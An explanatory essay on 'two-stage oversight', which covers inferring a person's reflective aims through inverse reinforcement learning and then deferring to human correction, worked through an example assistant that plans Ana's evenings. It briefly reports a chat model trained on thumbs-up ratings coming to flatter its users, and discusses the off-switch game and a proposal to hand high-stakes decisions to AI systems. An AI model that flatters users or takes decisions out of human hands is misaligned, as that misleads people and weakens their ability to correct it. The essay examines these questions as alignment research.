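# Two-stage oversight: learning what people would want on reflection, then deferring to them in use

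## The two stages and the ideas behind them

Two-stage oversight is an arrangement for AI systems that act on a person's behalf. In the inference stage, the system estimates the person's considered aims, meaning what she would want after informed, careful reflection. These may differ from what she does now and from what she says she wants. In the use stage, the system acts on that estimate while people keep the power to correct, redirect or stop the system.

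The name is a description rather than the title of any single proposal, and the parts come from separate lines of work: philosophy about what people want on reflection, machine-learning methods that estimate goals from behaviour, and research on keeping machines open to correction. Similar phrases are used with other meanings. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay from 2018, discusses learning what humans care about so that an AI system can pursue it better than they could. In the comments, one reader suggested doing the learning in two stages. The system would first learn under what conditions a person wants to work out her values (somewhere safe to think and talk, for instance), and then learn the values themselves from the lives she would prefer to lead. Both stages are inference, and the suggestion leaves open what the system should do if she objects to the result.

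### A loop around one person

Suppose Ana has an assistant that plans her evenings. On most nights she watches videos past midnight, but she also says she wants to sleep. At eleven o'clock the assistant can line up another video or start winding the evening down, and it has evidence for both choices.

The arrangement runs as a loop. The assistant estimates Ana's considered aims from what she watches, when she stops, and what she says about it the next day. It then acts on that estimate, perhaps by ending the queue at eleven. Ana may let that stand, restart the videos, tell the assistant to ask first next time, or switch it off for the night. Whatever she chooses becomes new evidence and shifts the estimate before the following evening. The word "stage" is a little misleading here, because after the first few nights inference and use run side by side.

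A correction therefore changes what the system is doing and also carries information about what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out how a robot can interpret that information. Their method considers what else the person could have done and translates each option into something the robot might do. For example, someone who hits the off switch could have done nothing instead, and the robot would have carried on with its plan. The switch makes the robot stand still from that moment, so it can conclude that the person prefers standing still to the rest of the plan. The same method covers a push on a robot arm or a spoken instruction. Researchers still use it, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models emergency stops and corrections in this way.

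Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried such a loop with a working assistant in *AssistanceZero*. They trained it to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player had in mind. In one case, the assistant built the walls too tall. The player broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with its help than without. But the players had a definite house to build, and a broken block is fairly unambiguous. Ana has no definite plan for her evenings, so if she restarts the videos at half past eleven, she may be correcting the assistant, or the restart may itself be a mistake.

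Because of that ambiguity, the use stage needs deference as well as learning. Deference means letting a human decision stand even when the system's own estimate favours another action. An assistant that treated Ana's override only as more evidence could weigh it against months of remarks about sleep, barely change its estimate, and turn the videos off again.

### The vocabulary

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. One possible reward function for Ana gives a high number to a rested morning and a low number to a fourth video, and another does the reverse. A policy specifies what someone does, or how likely she is to do each thing, in each situation. Ana's late nights are part of her policy, and they are evidence about her reward function, which nobody observes directly.

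Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains a policy by trial and error to score well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming that behaviour is optimal is awkward, because taken literally, every late night would be proof that Ana likes late nights best. Later methods often assume only that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often than worse ones, and that the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it.

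Bayesian versions of IRL keep many candidate reward functions in play at once. The prior is the probability the system gives each candidate before it sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. For a candidate *r* and a choice *c*, Bayes' rule connects them:

P(*r* | *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *r*) × P(*r*)

On the right, P(*r*) is the prior, and P(*c* | *r*) is the chance that a person with reward function *r* would make choice *c*. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one, is the posterior. Tonight's posterior becomes tomorrow's prior, so the assistant keeps what it learned from earlier choices. How much it learns from each choice depends on P(*c* | *r*), which is an assumption about psychology. If the assistant assumes that Ana rarely acts against her own aims, a late night is strong evidence that she wants the videos,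 but if it assumes that tired people often act against their aims, the same night is very weak evidence.

An error in these assumptions is called misspecification. The system may be wrong about how people choose. For example, it may assume that Ana picks each video when she actually watches whatever starts next. It may also be wrong about what people could care about. Perhaps those late hours are the only ones Ana has to herself, and the videos hardly matter to her. If no candidate reward function includes time alone, the true explanation starts with a probability of zero and stays at zero under Bayes' rule, no matter how many evenings the assistant observes.

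### Where the pieces came from

The inference stage takes its target from extrapolated volition, an old philosophical idea of roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky (2004) gave it an early form in AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. That essay already includes a safeguard against guessing. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young system should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself.

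*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person and the machine together in what is now usually called an assistance game. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, which comes from the human's reward function, and at the start only the human knows that function. In the simplest use of inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watches someone in the mornings can learn that coffee has a high reward and then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot is instead rewarded when the person gets her coffee. It also has a reason to keep learning what she values, because knowing more helps it serve her better. A related model, the off-switch game, is used to study when such a machine would gain by leaving a human in control of its off switch.

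One version of the 2016 model has a learning phase, in which human and robot take turns acting, followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts without supervision. Two-stage oversight keeps this split but also keeps the human involved in the second phase, so Ana can catch a bad estimate on any evening. A robot deployed alone receives no further evidence about the reward, so it keeps any errors it had when the learning phase ended.

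But keeping a person in the loop has a drawback, because the system keeps acting on her and may change what she wants. The 2016 model treats her reward function as fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference change from one round to the next, which is more realistic. Preference influence is the narrower case in which the system's own actions cause the change, whether or not anyone intended it.

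### Which aims count

These methods leave open what the system should estimate. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow, and Ana's case shows how easily they can differ. Suppose she says at breakfast that she wants an early night, then at half past eleven tells the assistant to play one more video.

| Target | The system does | Ana's assistant at half past eleven |
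|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | plays the next video, even if it runs for two hours |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by telling it | looks for a short one, if she meant ten more minutes |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | keeps the videos coming past midnight, as on most nights |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | goes by what she would choose with tomorrow's tiredness clearly in view |
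| Interests | what is objectively best for her | steers her to bed if sleep is better for her, whatever she would choose |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | also considers the neighbour behind the thin wall |

Revealed preferences are the easiest of the six to collect, but Gabriel's case against relying on them applies closely to Ana. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future so steeply that the next half hour matters more to them than all of tomorrow. Some preferences are malicious, and others have adapted to hardship, so that people with little hope ask for less. Behaviour is also evidence only about situations people actually face, which excludes most emergencies.

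Considered aims are closest to informed preferences, but put more weight on reflection. Gabriel's version requires good information and sound reasoning about means, whereas careful reflection may also lead a person to revise her ends. Two of Gabriel's objections still apply. First, the system has to apply a corrective filter to the choices it observes, so it no longer just reads preferences off the data. Second, a well-informed person may reflect carefully and still want to harm herself or others, so some limits on what the system may do have to come from something other than her considered aims.

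A person's considered aims can differ from their interests, though the two are easy to confuse, particularly when the subject is sleep. If Ana would still choose the videos after thinking it through with all the facts, then watching them is her considered aim, even if it is bad for her. An assistant that sends her to bed anyway is acting on her interests instead of that aim, which is better described as paternalism than as inference.

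Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the six. For whole societies, he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It instead defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only means to something else. This definition is more practical for a system that has to learn its target from evidence, because people can be asked about choices they made by such criteria.

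### Chat models trained on ratings

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that, in practice, efforts to align AI rely heavily on what people's choices or clicks suggest they want, although people may not benefit from what they click on.

Training a chat model on human ratings partly resembles the loop, because human reactions change the model's behaviour and people then react to the new behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine: the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to those signals. But a thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer at the time, which is not the same as what she would want on reflection. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had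 probably helped to make the model flatter its users, and it began withdrawing the update four days after starting the release. The ratings also train one model for everybody, whereas Ana's assistant needs an estimate of what Ana wants. Laidlaw and colleagues add that this kind of training rewards the appearance of help, since raters can be fooled, and gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goals or to ask what she meant. In an assistance game the machine's payoff depends on the person's actual reward function, so it gains nothing by fooling her, but it needs an accurate model of how she behaves.

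Developers have also begun to state both halves of the arrangement as intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's chat model to attend to a user's final goals and long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate desires, while respecting her right to decide matters within her own life. It also asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when the model is confident in its own reasoning. The document acknowledges that training may fall short of this, and a written intention is not evidence of how a model will behave.

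### Three questions

Whether Ana would be wise to accept such an assistant depends on three things. The first is whether its estimate of what she would want on reflection is right. She might choose the sleep, the videos, or something the assistant has never considered. The second is whether it keeps deferring to her. After a year of evenings, its estimate may be close to certain, and she will still sometimes want to overrule it. The third is whether it changes the preferences it is trying to estimate. If it ends the videos at eleven every night and Ana comes to like going to bed early, her approval may show that its estimate was right from the start, or only that she has got used to the routine.

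## What it means to want something on reflection

Ana's assistant can be right or wrong about what she would want on reflection only if there is a definite answer. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have all tried to define what a person would want on reflection, mostly as what she would want after some process, such as learning facts or removing contradictions. They disagree about the process, and two different processes could leave Ana wanting different things.

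### Ideal advisers

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and when they bear on what she is about to do. The inputs are her present desires and the facts, and the output is the desires that survive this exposure or arise from it. If Ana pictured the next morning in detail every night at half past eleven, and her wish for another video faded, that wish would fail Brandt's test.

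We can't simply adopt all the desires of a better-informed self. A fully informed Ana would not want to look anything up, but the real Ana often should. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Ana is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. In another paper from the same year, Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

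Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), also required the adviser to have made her desires more coherent and unified. He expected all fully rational advisers to agree about what to want in any given situation.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a process that involves no adviser. A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles. Where they conflict, she may revise either, until everything fits together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He was concerned with justice, but people can apply the same process to their own aims.

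Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, once did this to himself, in an episode that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell. Savage had proposed axioms under which a rational person maximises expected utility. The economist Maurice Allais confronted him with two choices. One was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain money. The other was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and there he preferred the larger prize. No set of utilities allows both answers. Writing *u* for utility and counting money in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the certain money wins only if

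0.11 *u*(5) > 0.10 *u*(25) + 0.01 *u*(0),

and the larger prize wins only if the same inequality runs the other way.

Savage then redescribed both choices as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the first eleven matter, and on those eleven the two choices are identical. He concluded that his second preference had been an error and kept the axioms, while Allais kept the preferences and rejected the axioms. Reflective equilibrium permits either move, and Savage wrote that deduction is usually of little help in deciding between them. Someone who saw the lottery version first would probably never have formed the preferences that troubled Savage.

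### Extrapolation and the absent operator

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition starts from a case as simple as Lonnie's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B, so box B is what he wants in the sense that matters. The full procedure changes Fred much more, into someone who thinks faster, has grown up in the company of others, and is closer to the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred means to kill Steve and believes that he is protecting people, when really he hates Steve. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would no longer wish to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky would not count that wish as part of what Fred wants. The procedure also uses only those desires that Fred would want it to use.

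Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust the extrapolation. Spread is high when the extrapolation could have several different results. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred will want a banana only if he does not get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now, ranging from a result he would agree with as soon as he heard it to one he would find incomprehensible.

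Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replaced the idealised person with a real one who is rarely consulted. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, the system needs guidance on a decision and flips a coin weighted to come up heads about once in 100,000 times. If it comes up heads, the system gives a human operator the context and asks for her verdict, which may take her hours and can arrive long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system uses the decision, its context and what it knows about the operator to predict the verdict she would give if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction without waiting for her. In a project listed on the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* page, Christiano presented this as a middle course between putting a human in charge of every decision and leaving a system to pursue a goal unsupervised.

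For Ana, the assistant would guess what she would say if it rang her the following afternoon and gave her an hour to think. This is a modest idealisation, and its practical advantage over the others is that people can sometimes check the prediction, because the situation it describes occasionally happens. Nobody could check a prediction about what a fully informed Ana would say. The disadvantage is that the output includes any mistake the operator would still make after hours of thought.

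### The economists' version

Economists ran into this problem when experiments showed that people's choices shift with details nobody considers important. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already been given the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

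Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a criterion that leaves such conflicts unresolved. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of a situation that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant, such as the time of choosing or which option is the default. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never picks *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. The planner follows the unambiguous choices and accepts the remaining ambiguity. This relation has no cycles, so any finite set of options contains at least one to which no other is unambiguously preferred.

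At breakfast Ana chooses an early night, and at half past eleven she chooses the video. Someone could trust the breakfast choice because she made it away from temptation, or the late one because only then does she feel what the video is worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict and hold that patterns of choice cannot settle it. A planner may discard one of the choices as unreliable, but needs a reason that doesn't come from the choices themselves. But if Ana rejects staying up until three at both times of day, the assistant can act on that.

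Preference purification, a more ambitious approach, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues describe a method, due to Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The doctor fits the answers to a model of choice with terms for misjudged probabilities and an exaggerated dislike of losses. The doctor then sets those terms to their unbiased values and acts on the consistent preferences that remain. This method is very close to the inference stage and depends just as heavily on its model of error, which behaviour alone cannot confirm.

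Infante and colleagues object that the method assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even if he had perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, and all the information ever published, his choice might still depend on the placement. He would know what fruit does for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts do not settle which matters more, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. He could make up a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but it would be hard to claim that the ordinary Joe had it all along.

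The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification was one of their targets, replied that it needs no inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets every one of them. She would plainly not binge if she were fully rational, and her own attitudes are the evidence for that. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but they did not withdraw the objection. Another defence drops the hidden process and defines purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were coherent. This removes the inner agent but leaves open which attitude should give way, since Ana could become coherent by giving up either the videos or the regret. Hausman's example works because everything the woman believes and feels counts against the binge.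 When a person's attitudes agree like that, an assistant has good grounds for calling a choice a mistake. Joe, however, probably has no underlying preference about dessert for an assistant to recover.

### Can one adviser compare every life?

Ideal advisers have a much harder job than choosing dessert. Norlin (1995) explained in a review of the philosopher Connie Rosati's work that they must imagine the various ways a life could go as well as understand them intellectually. The journalist Christopher Hitchens's case illustrates the difference. He must have known that waterboarding was very unpleasant when he defended it as an interrogation technique, but he later agreed to undergo it, and the experience quickly changed his mind.

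David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that one person could have this knowledge of every life open to her. What some lives are like depends partly on what the person living them does not know. A woman who has never seriously considered leaving a closed religious community experiences its certainties in a way that an adviser who has lived ten other lives cannot. Trying the lives one after another fails because each changes how the next one feels. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next and got all her memories back at the end, it would be unclear which of those outlooks she should judge from.

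One answer is that a definition need not settle every comparison. There is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins, and an account of someone's good can also leave cases open. This answer is nearly enough for Ana's assistant, which compares kinds of evenings she has mostly lived through already. It helps less with choices such as whether to have children or leave a religion, where the possible lives differ most and a person would most want advice.

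It is also unclear why Ana should listen to her adviser, since having so much information might make the adviser a stranger to her. Sobel pointed out that such an adviser might see the actual person's life as many people see life after severe brain damage, and think her better off dead. Rosati questioned the adviser's authority because the adviser is built from the person's present motivations, which may conflict with her ideal of who to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that personal ideals are themselves among a person's motivations, so the adviser has them from the start. That is a fair answer, but the added information could change those ideals too.

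A more practical repair is to limit the adviser to recommendations that she could justify to the actual person. Yudkowsky's measure of distance sets a similar limit. He thought a friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept Fred's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He did not extend this rule to very powerful machines, because a genie that warns Fred and then grants him a fatal wish has not helped him. For distant selves, he suggested taking warnings more seriously than instructions. An 80% chance that our much wiser descendants will value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow, is probably a reason to stop people destroying it, but may not be a reason to fill our lives with it. He called these rules provisional. Two-stage oversight applies the friends' rule to machines as well, so preventing the fatal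 wish depends on limits that do not come from Fred's aims.

### Two orders of reflection

Suppose Ana sits down to decide how she wants her evenings to go. She has ten hours between nine at night, when she is free, and seven in the morning, when she gets up. She has three commitments, and each seems right to her on its own: eight hours in bed, two hours to herself, and an hour on the phone with her father, who lives alone. Any two of them fit, but all three would take eleven hours.

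She plans as people usually do, by settling one thing and fitting the next around it. If she starts with sleep and then adds time for her father, she has one hour left for herself, and decides in hindsight that she wanted two only because she was always worn out. If she starts with time alone and then adds time for her father, she gets seven hours in bed, and decides that eight was just a number she had read somewhere. Either way, she has considered the same commitments and facts, and she ends with a consistent plan that she approves of.

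Weighing all three at once would work if Ana already knew how much sleep an hour alone is worth to her. If she doesn't, she has to decide that while she reflects, and her starting point affects what she decides. In that sense she constructs part of her preference rather than finding it. A second look would show that some of these results are mistakes. If Ana always chose the same plan after seeing both, only that plan would be stable. The case is harder if she would keep whichever plan she reached first, even after seeing the other.

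An assistant that simulated Ana's Sunday a thousand times might find that half the runs ended one way and half the other. Another year of data on her evenings might not change that split, because there would be no single true answer for the data to reveal. So the assistant should keep both results and look at what each implies for its next step.

| Possible step | If she starts with sleep | If she starts with time alone | What the assistant can do |
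|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an hour free for her father | wants it | wants it | go ahead |
| Stop the videos at midnight | wants it | wants it | go ahead, and let her restart them |
| Stop the videos at eleven | wants it | does not want it | ask her, or follow her choice that night |
| Give up her place in a late-night chess league with a long waiting list | wants it | does not want it | leave the place alone unless she decides |

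In the table, one step counts as better than another only if it is better by every conclusion she could stably reach. This is Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, with the order of reflection treated as one more ancillary condition. It also matches Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open and wait for a decision where extrapolation gives a spread of answers. The assistant could suggest a compromise, such as bed at half past eleven and an hour and a half alone. That might be a very good suggestion, but it would be the assistant's own, since neither of her reflections ended there.

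The wording of a question can influence the answer. Asking Ana how tired she has been this week starts her thinking about sleep, which may sway her choice. Showing her both plans side by side, with the reasoning that leads to each, is better, though whichever plan comes first on the page may still sway her.

### Preferences about preferences

Ana may have views about how to settle such things. Perhaps she does not want tiredness to determine her choices, or thinks she should put other people first whenever she plans. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that a system should learn these higher-order preferences and use only them to correct the preferences it infers from a person's behaviour. Higher-order preferences may concern influences the person would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry, or properties she would like her decisions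 to have, such as consistency from day to day. An influence therefore counts as a bias only if she, at some level, regards it as one.

Higher-order preferences can conflict too. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. Most people would want to avoid choosing like that, and might adopt the rule that options they do not take should not affect their choice. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, breaks the same rule for a good reason. She needs a preference one level higher to justify the exception.

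Armstrong let higher levels of preference overrule lower ones, and stopped after a few levels because an endless series might not converge. He admitted he did not know how to weigh one level against another. Giving the higher level priority is hard to defend in general, since Ana's rule against wasting time is not obviously wiser than her enjoyment of wasting it. He also saw that a system could steer the result by choosing which questions to ask. He suggested working from behaviour the system can no longer affect, such as the past year's, and staying close to the higher-order preferences that people feel most strongly about. If Ana already believed that other people come first, she could use that belief to decide where to begin on Sunday. But if she formed the belief on Sunday, the result would still depend on order, only one level higher.

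### Outside familiar conditions

All these procedures assume that more thought or information leads to better answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI alignment, has argued that human judgement may stop working outside the conditions that shaped it. In one of Dai's examples, a person playing a game on an immensely powerful computer finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and she has to decide whether she may switch it off. Her instincts come from a narrow range of situations, none of them like this one, and leaving the game running is also a decision, which might be very wasteful.

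Dai suggested learning from idealised people who live in safe and familiar surroundings. One objection is that people in a strange situation know things about it that nobody can work out from afar, as Hitchens found. But idealised people may seek out any experience they think they need, and unlike real people they can wait until they are ready for it. Others distrust reflection more than instinct, because grand theories have persuaded people that killing a whole class would bring on a golden age, despite their gut feeling that killing so many was wrong. Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. An assistant could treat disagreement between them as a warning. They would rarely disagree about Ana's videos. But if the assistant were considering a drug that removed the need for sleep, her past evenings would be very little evidence of what she would want, and it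 should be much less confident.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argued that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, even carefully refined ones. A preference ranks one option above another but contains no reasons. On their account, people form preferences from values such as health, honesty or beauty. They judge the options by each value separately, combine those judgments where they can, and then decide.

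Sometimes the verdicts cannot be combined into a single ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for emigrating would settle the choice, but it may well not. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward function learned for Ana will therefore contain a rate of exchange between sleep and solitude whether or not she has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that can leave some options unranked, such as a separate score for each value.

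Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim at the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This helps where Ana's preferences change or conflict, because a good human assistant would know to ask, or to leave the chess league alone. But a good assistant also has to know what Ana is trying to do, so it would still need to infer her aims. They themselves favour models that link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. I think their argument counts heavily against using a single complete ranking as the target, and much less against using considered aims that may have gaps.

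*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to idealisation itself. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions are merely ancillary, and they can't work this out from preferences. Whoever decides brings in outside views about how people ought to live. This applies to Brandt and Railton, whose definitions depend on the word "relevant" or on an idea of error. Armstrong and Yudkowsky partly avoid the problem by letting the person's own wishes govern the process, but somebody still has to choose the procedure that collects those wishes. Edelman and colleagues would prefer a system to represent what people value and why. An assistant might then learn that a user who asks about health means vitality and joy, rather than the longest possible life. They describe the work as still mostly theoretical.

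### Would reflection converge?

If everyone's reflection ended in the same place, the order would affect only how long it took to get there. Smith expected fully rational people to converge in this way, but Yudkowsky did not expect even one person's reflection to have a single possible endpoint. Fred would need years of learning before he could design an AI, and the different people he might become in those years would probably design different ones. Yudkowsky also left open whether different reasonable starting definitions of the process, each allowed to improve itself, would settle into the same final definition or different ones.

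The question has become more pressing as people consider giving AI systems large decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued that reflective AIs are more likely than people to find moral facts, if there are any. If there are none, the AIs should act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would end up with one theory of population ethics, 30% with another and 20% with a third, the theories would get seats in those proportions. This plan does not need people to converge, but it does need a reliable forecast of how they would divide. It would also give AI systems most high-stakes decisions once they had passed tests of alignment and judgement, which is very different from keeping people able to overrule them. Even if moral facts exist and settle population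 ethics, they might have no bearing on personal choices, such as whether Ana should spend her last free hour alone or asleep.

Edelman and colleagues use a different standard: they want models that distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on further reflection from changes caused by pressure, manipulation or drift. This helps rule out bad ways of changing someone's values, but it does not guarantee that reflection leads to a single set of values, since both of Ana's Sundays would pass.

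Most of this debate is about what humanity would want rather than what one person would, which adds the problem of combining the views of people who disagree. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. In his proposal, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject adding up preferences altogether, and would have people agree on norms for each kind of system. Both approaches still depend on individuals, whose own reflection may be unsettled.

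A parliament could also represent Ana alone, with seats for each of the conclusions she might reach. It might compromise on bed at eleven on weekdays and midnight at weekends, and it would get more done than an assistant that acts only where her possible conclusions agree. But she might not like the compromise, and since she is only one person, the assistant can find out more simply by proposing it to her on Sunday.

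## Inferring aims from imperfect behaviour

Suppose Ana would, on reflection, settle on wanting either the sleep or the videos. Her assistant still can't watch her reflect, so it has to infer what she would want from a record of her evenings, even though some of what she does is a mistake by her own standards. The standard method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and much of the later work tries to make its model of the person more realistic.

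### Ten nights of evidence

Besides its candidate reward functions and a prior, Bayesian IRL needs a choice model, which gives the chance of each choice under each candidate. The usual choice model is the noisily rational one. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use a version that comes to this for a single decision:

P(*a* | *r*) = exp(β *Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β *Q*(*b*))

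Here *Q*(*a*) is the total value of option *a* under reward function *r*, including whatever follows from it, and the sum runs over every option *b* she had. The number β sets how reliably she picks better options. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero. With two options, only the gap between their values matters. If β is 1, she chooses the better option 80% of the time when the gap is 1.39, and 94% of the time when it is twice as large.

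Ana stays up late on eight nights out of ten. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, "prefers staying up" and "prefers sleep", and assumes that she follows her preference 80% of the time. Each late night then multiplies the odds on "prefers staying up" by four, and each early night divides them by four. Together, the ten nights multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. An assistant that started at even odds would now be 99.98% sure that Ana prefers staying up.

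That is a lot of confidence to get from ten evenings. Some of it comes from treating each night as independent evidence. If a new series came out that week and Ana was working through it, the eight late nights are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. The bigger problem is that the list of candidates leaves out a person who wants to sleep and usually fails to. If we add "prefers sleep but gives in" and it also predicts late nights 80% of the time, the assistant cannot distinguish it from "prefers staying up", however many nights it records.

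Then Ana installs an app that locks her out of the videos at eleven. Someone who wants to stay up has little use for such an app, but someone who keeps giving in might well want one. Suppose she is equally likely to install it if she prefers staying up or if she prefers sleep and mostly gets it, and 12 times as likely if she prefers sleep but gives in.

| Candidate | Late nights predicted | Probability after ten nights | Probability after the app |
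|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers staying up | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Prefers sleep | 20% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Prefers sleep but gives in | 80% | 50% | 92% |

The assistant learned from a single download what it could not learn from the ten nights, but only because somebody had put a third candidate on the list and a 12 in the choice model. If the right number were 2, because plenty of people install such apps on a friend's advice and forget about them, the assistant should be only 67% sure. It cannot tell from Ana's record which number is right.

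Finally, the assistant chooses an action by working out how good each one would be under each candidate and weighting the results by the candidates' probabilities. Suppose Ana gains one unit from having the videos stopped at eleven if she prefers sleep, and loses one if she prefers staying up. After the ten nights the expected gain is about zero, and after the app it is 0.85. But if she is watching a live final she has waited for all year, she might lose 20 units from a wrong stop. The expected gain is then negative, so the assistant should leave the videos on even though it is 92% sure she prefers sleep in general.

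### Giving the mistakes a shape

So far, "gives in" has a number but no explanation of why it happens. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built choice models in which particular mistakes have particular causes. They began with a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

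One cause they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. A reward at delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. Ana's late video might have a value of 4 and a rested morning a value of 6, with delay measured in hours and *k* set to 0.1. At half past seven in the morning, the video is 16 hours away and counts for 1.54, while the next morning is 24 hours away and counts for 1.76, so she plans to sleep. At half past eleven at night, the video counts for its full 4 and the morning, now eight hours away, counts for 3.33, so she watches. Her values are the same at both times, and an assistant with this choice model can explain both choices by one reward function. With a noisily rational model, it would have to treat one of them as noise.

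People also differ in whether they foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues illustrated this with walkers looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the shop instead. They call her naive because she did not predict that the shop would tempt her. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Ana's lock-out app serves the same purpose as Beth's detour. A naive Ana would never install one, because every evening she would expect to stop in time. The assistant should therefore infer little from the absence of an app.

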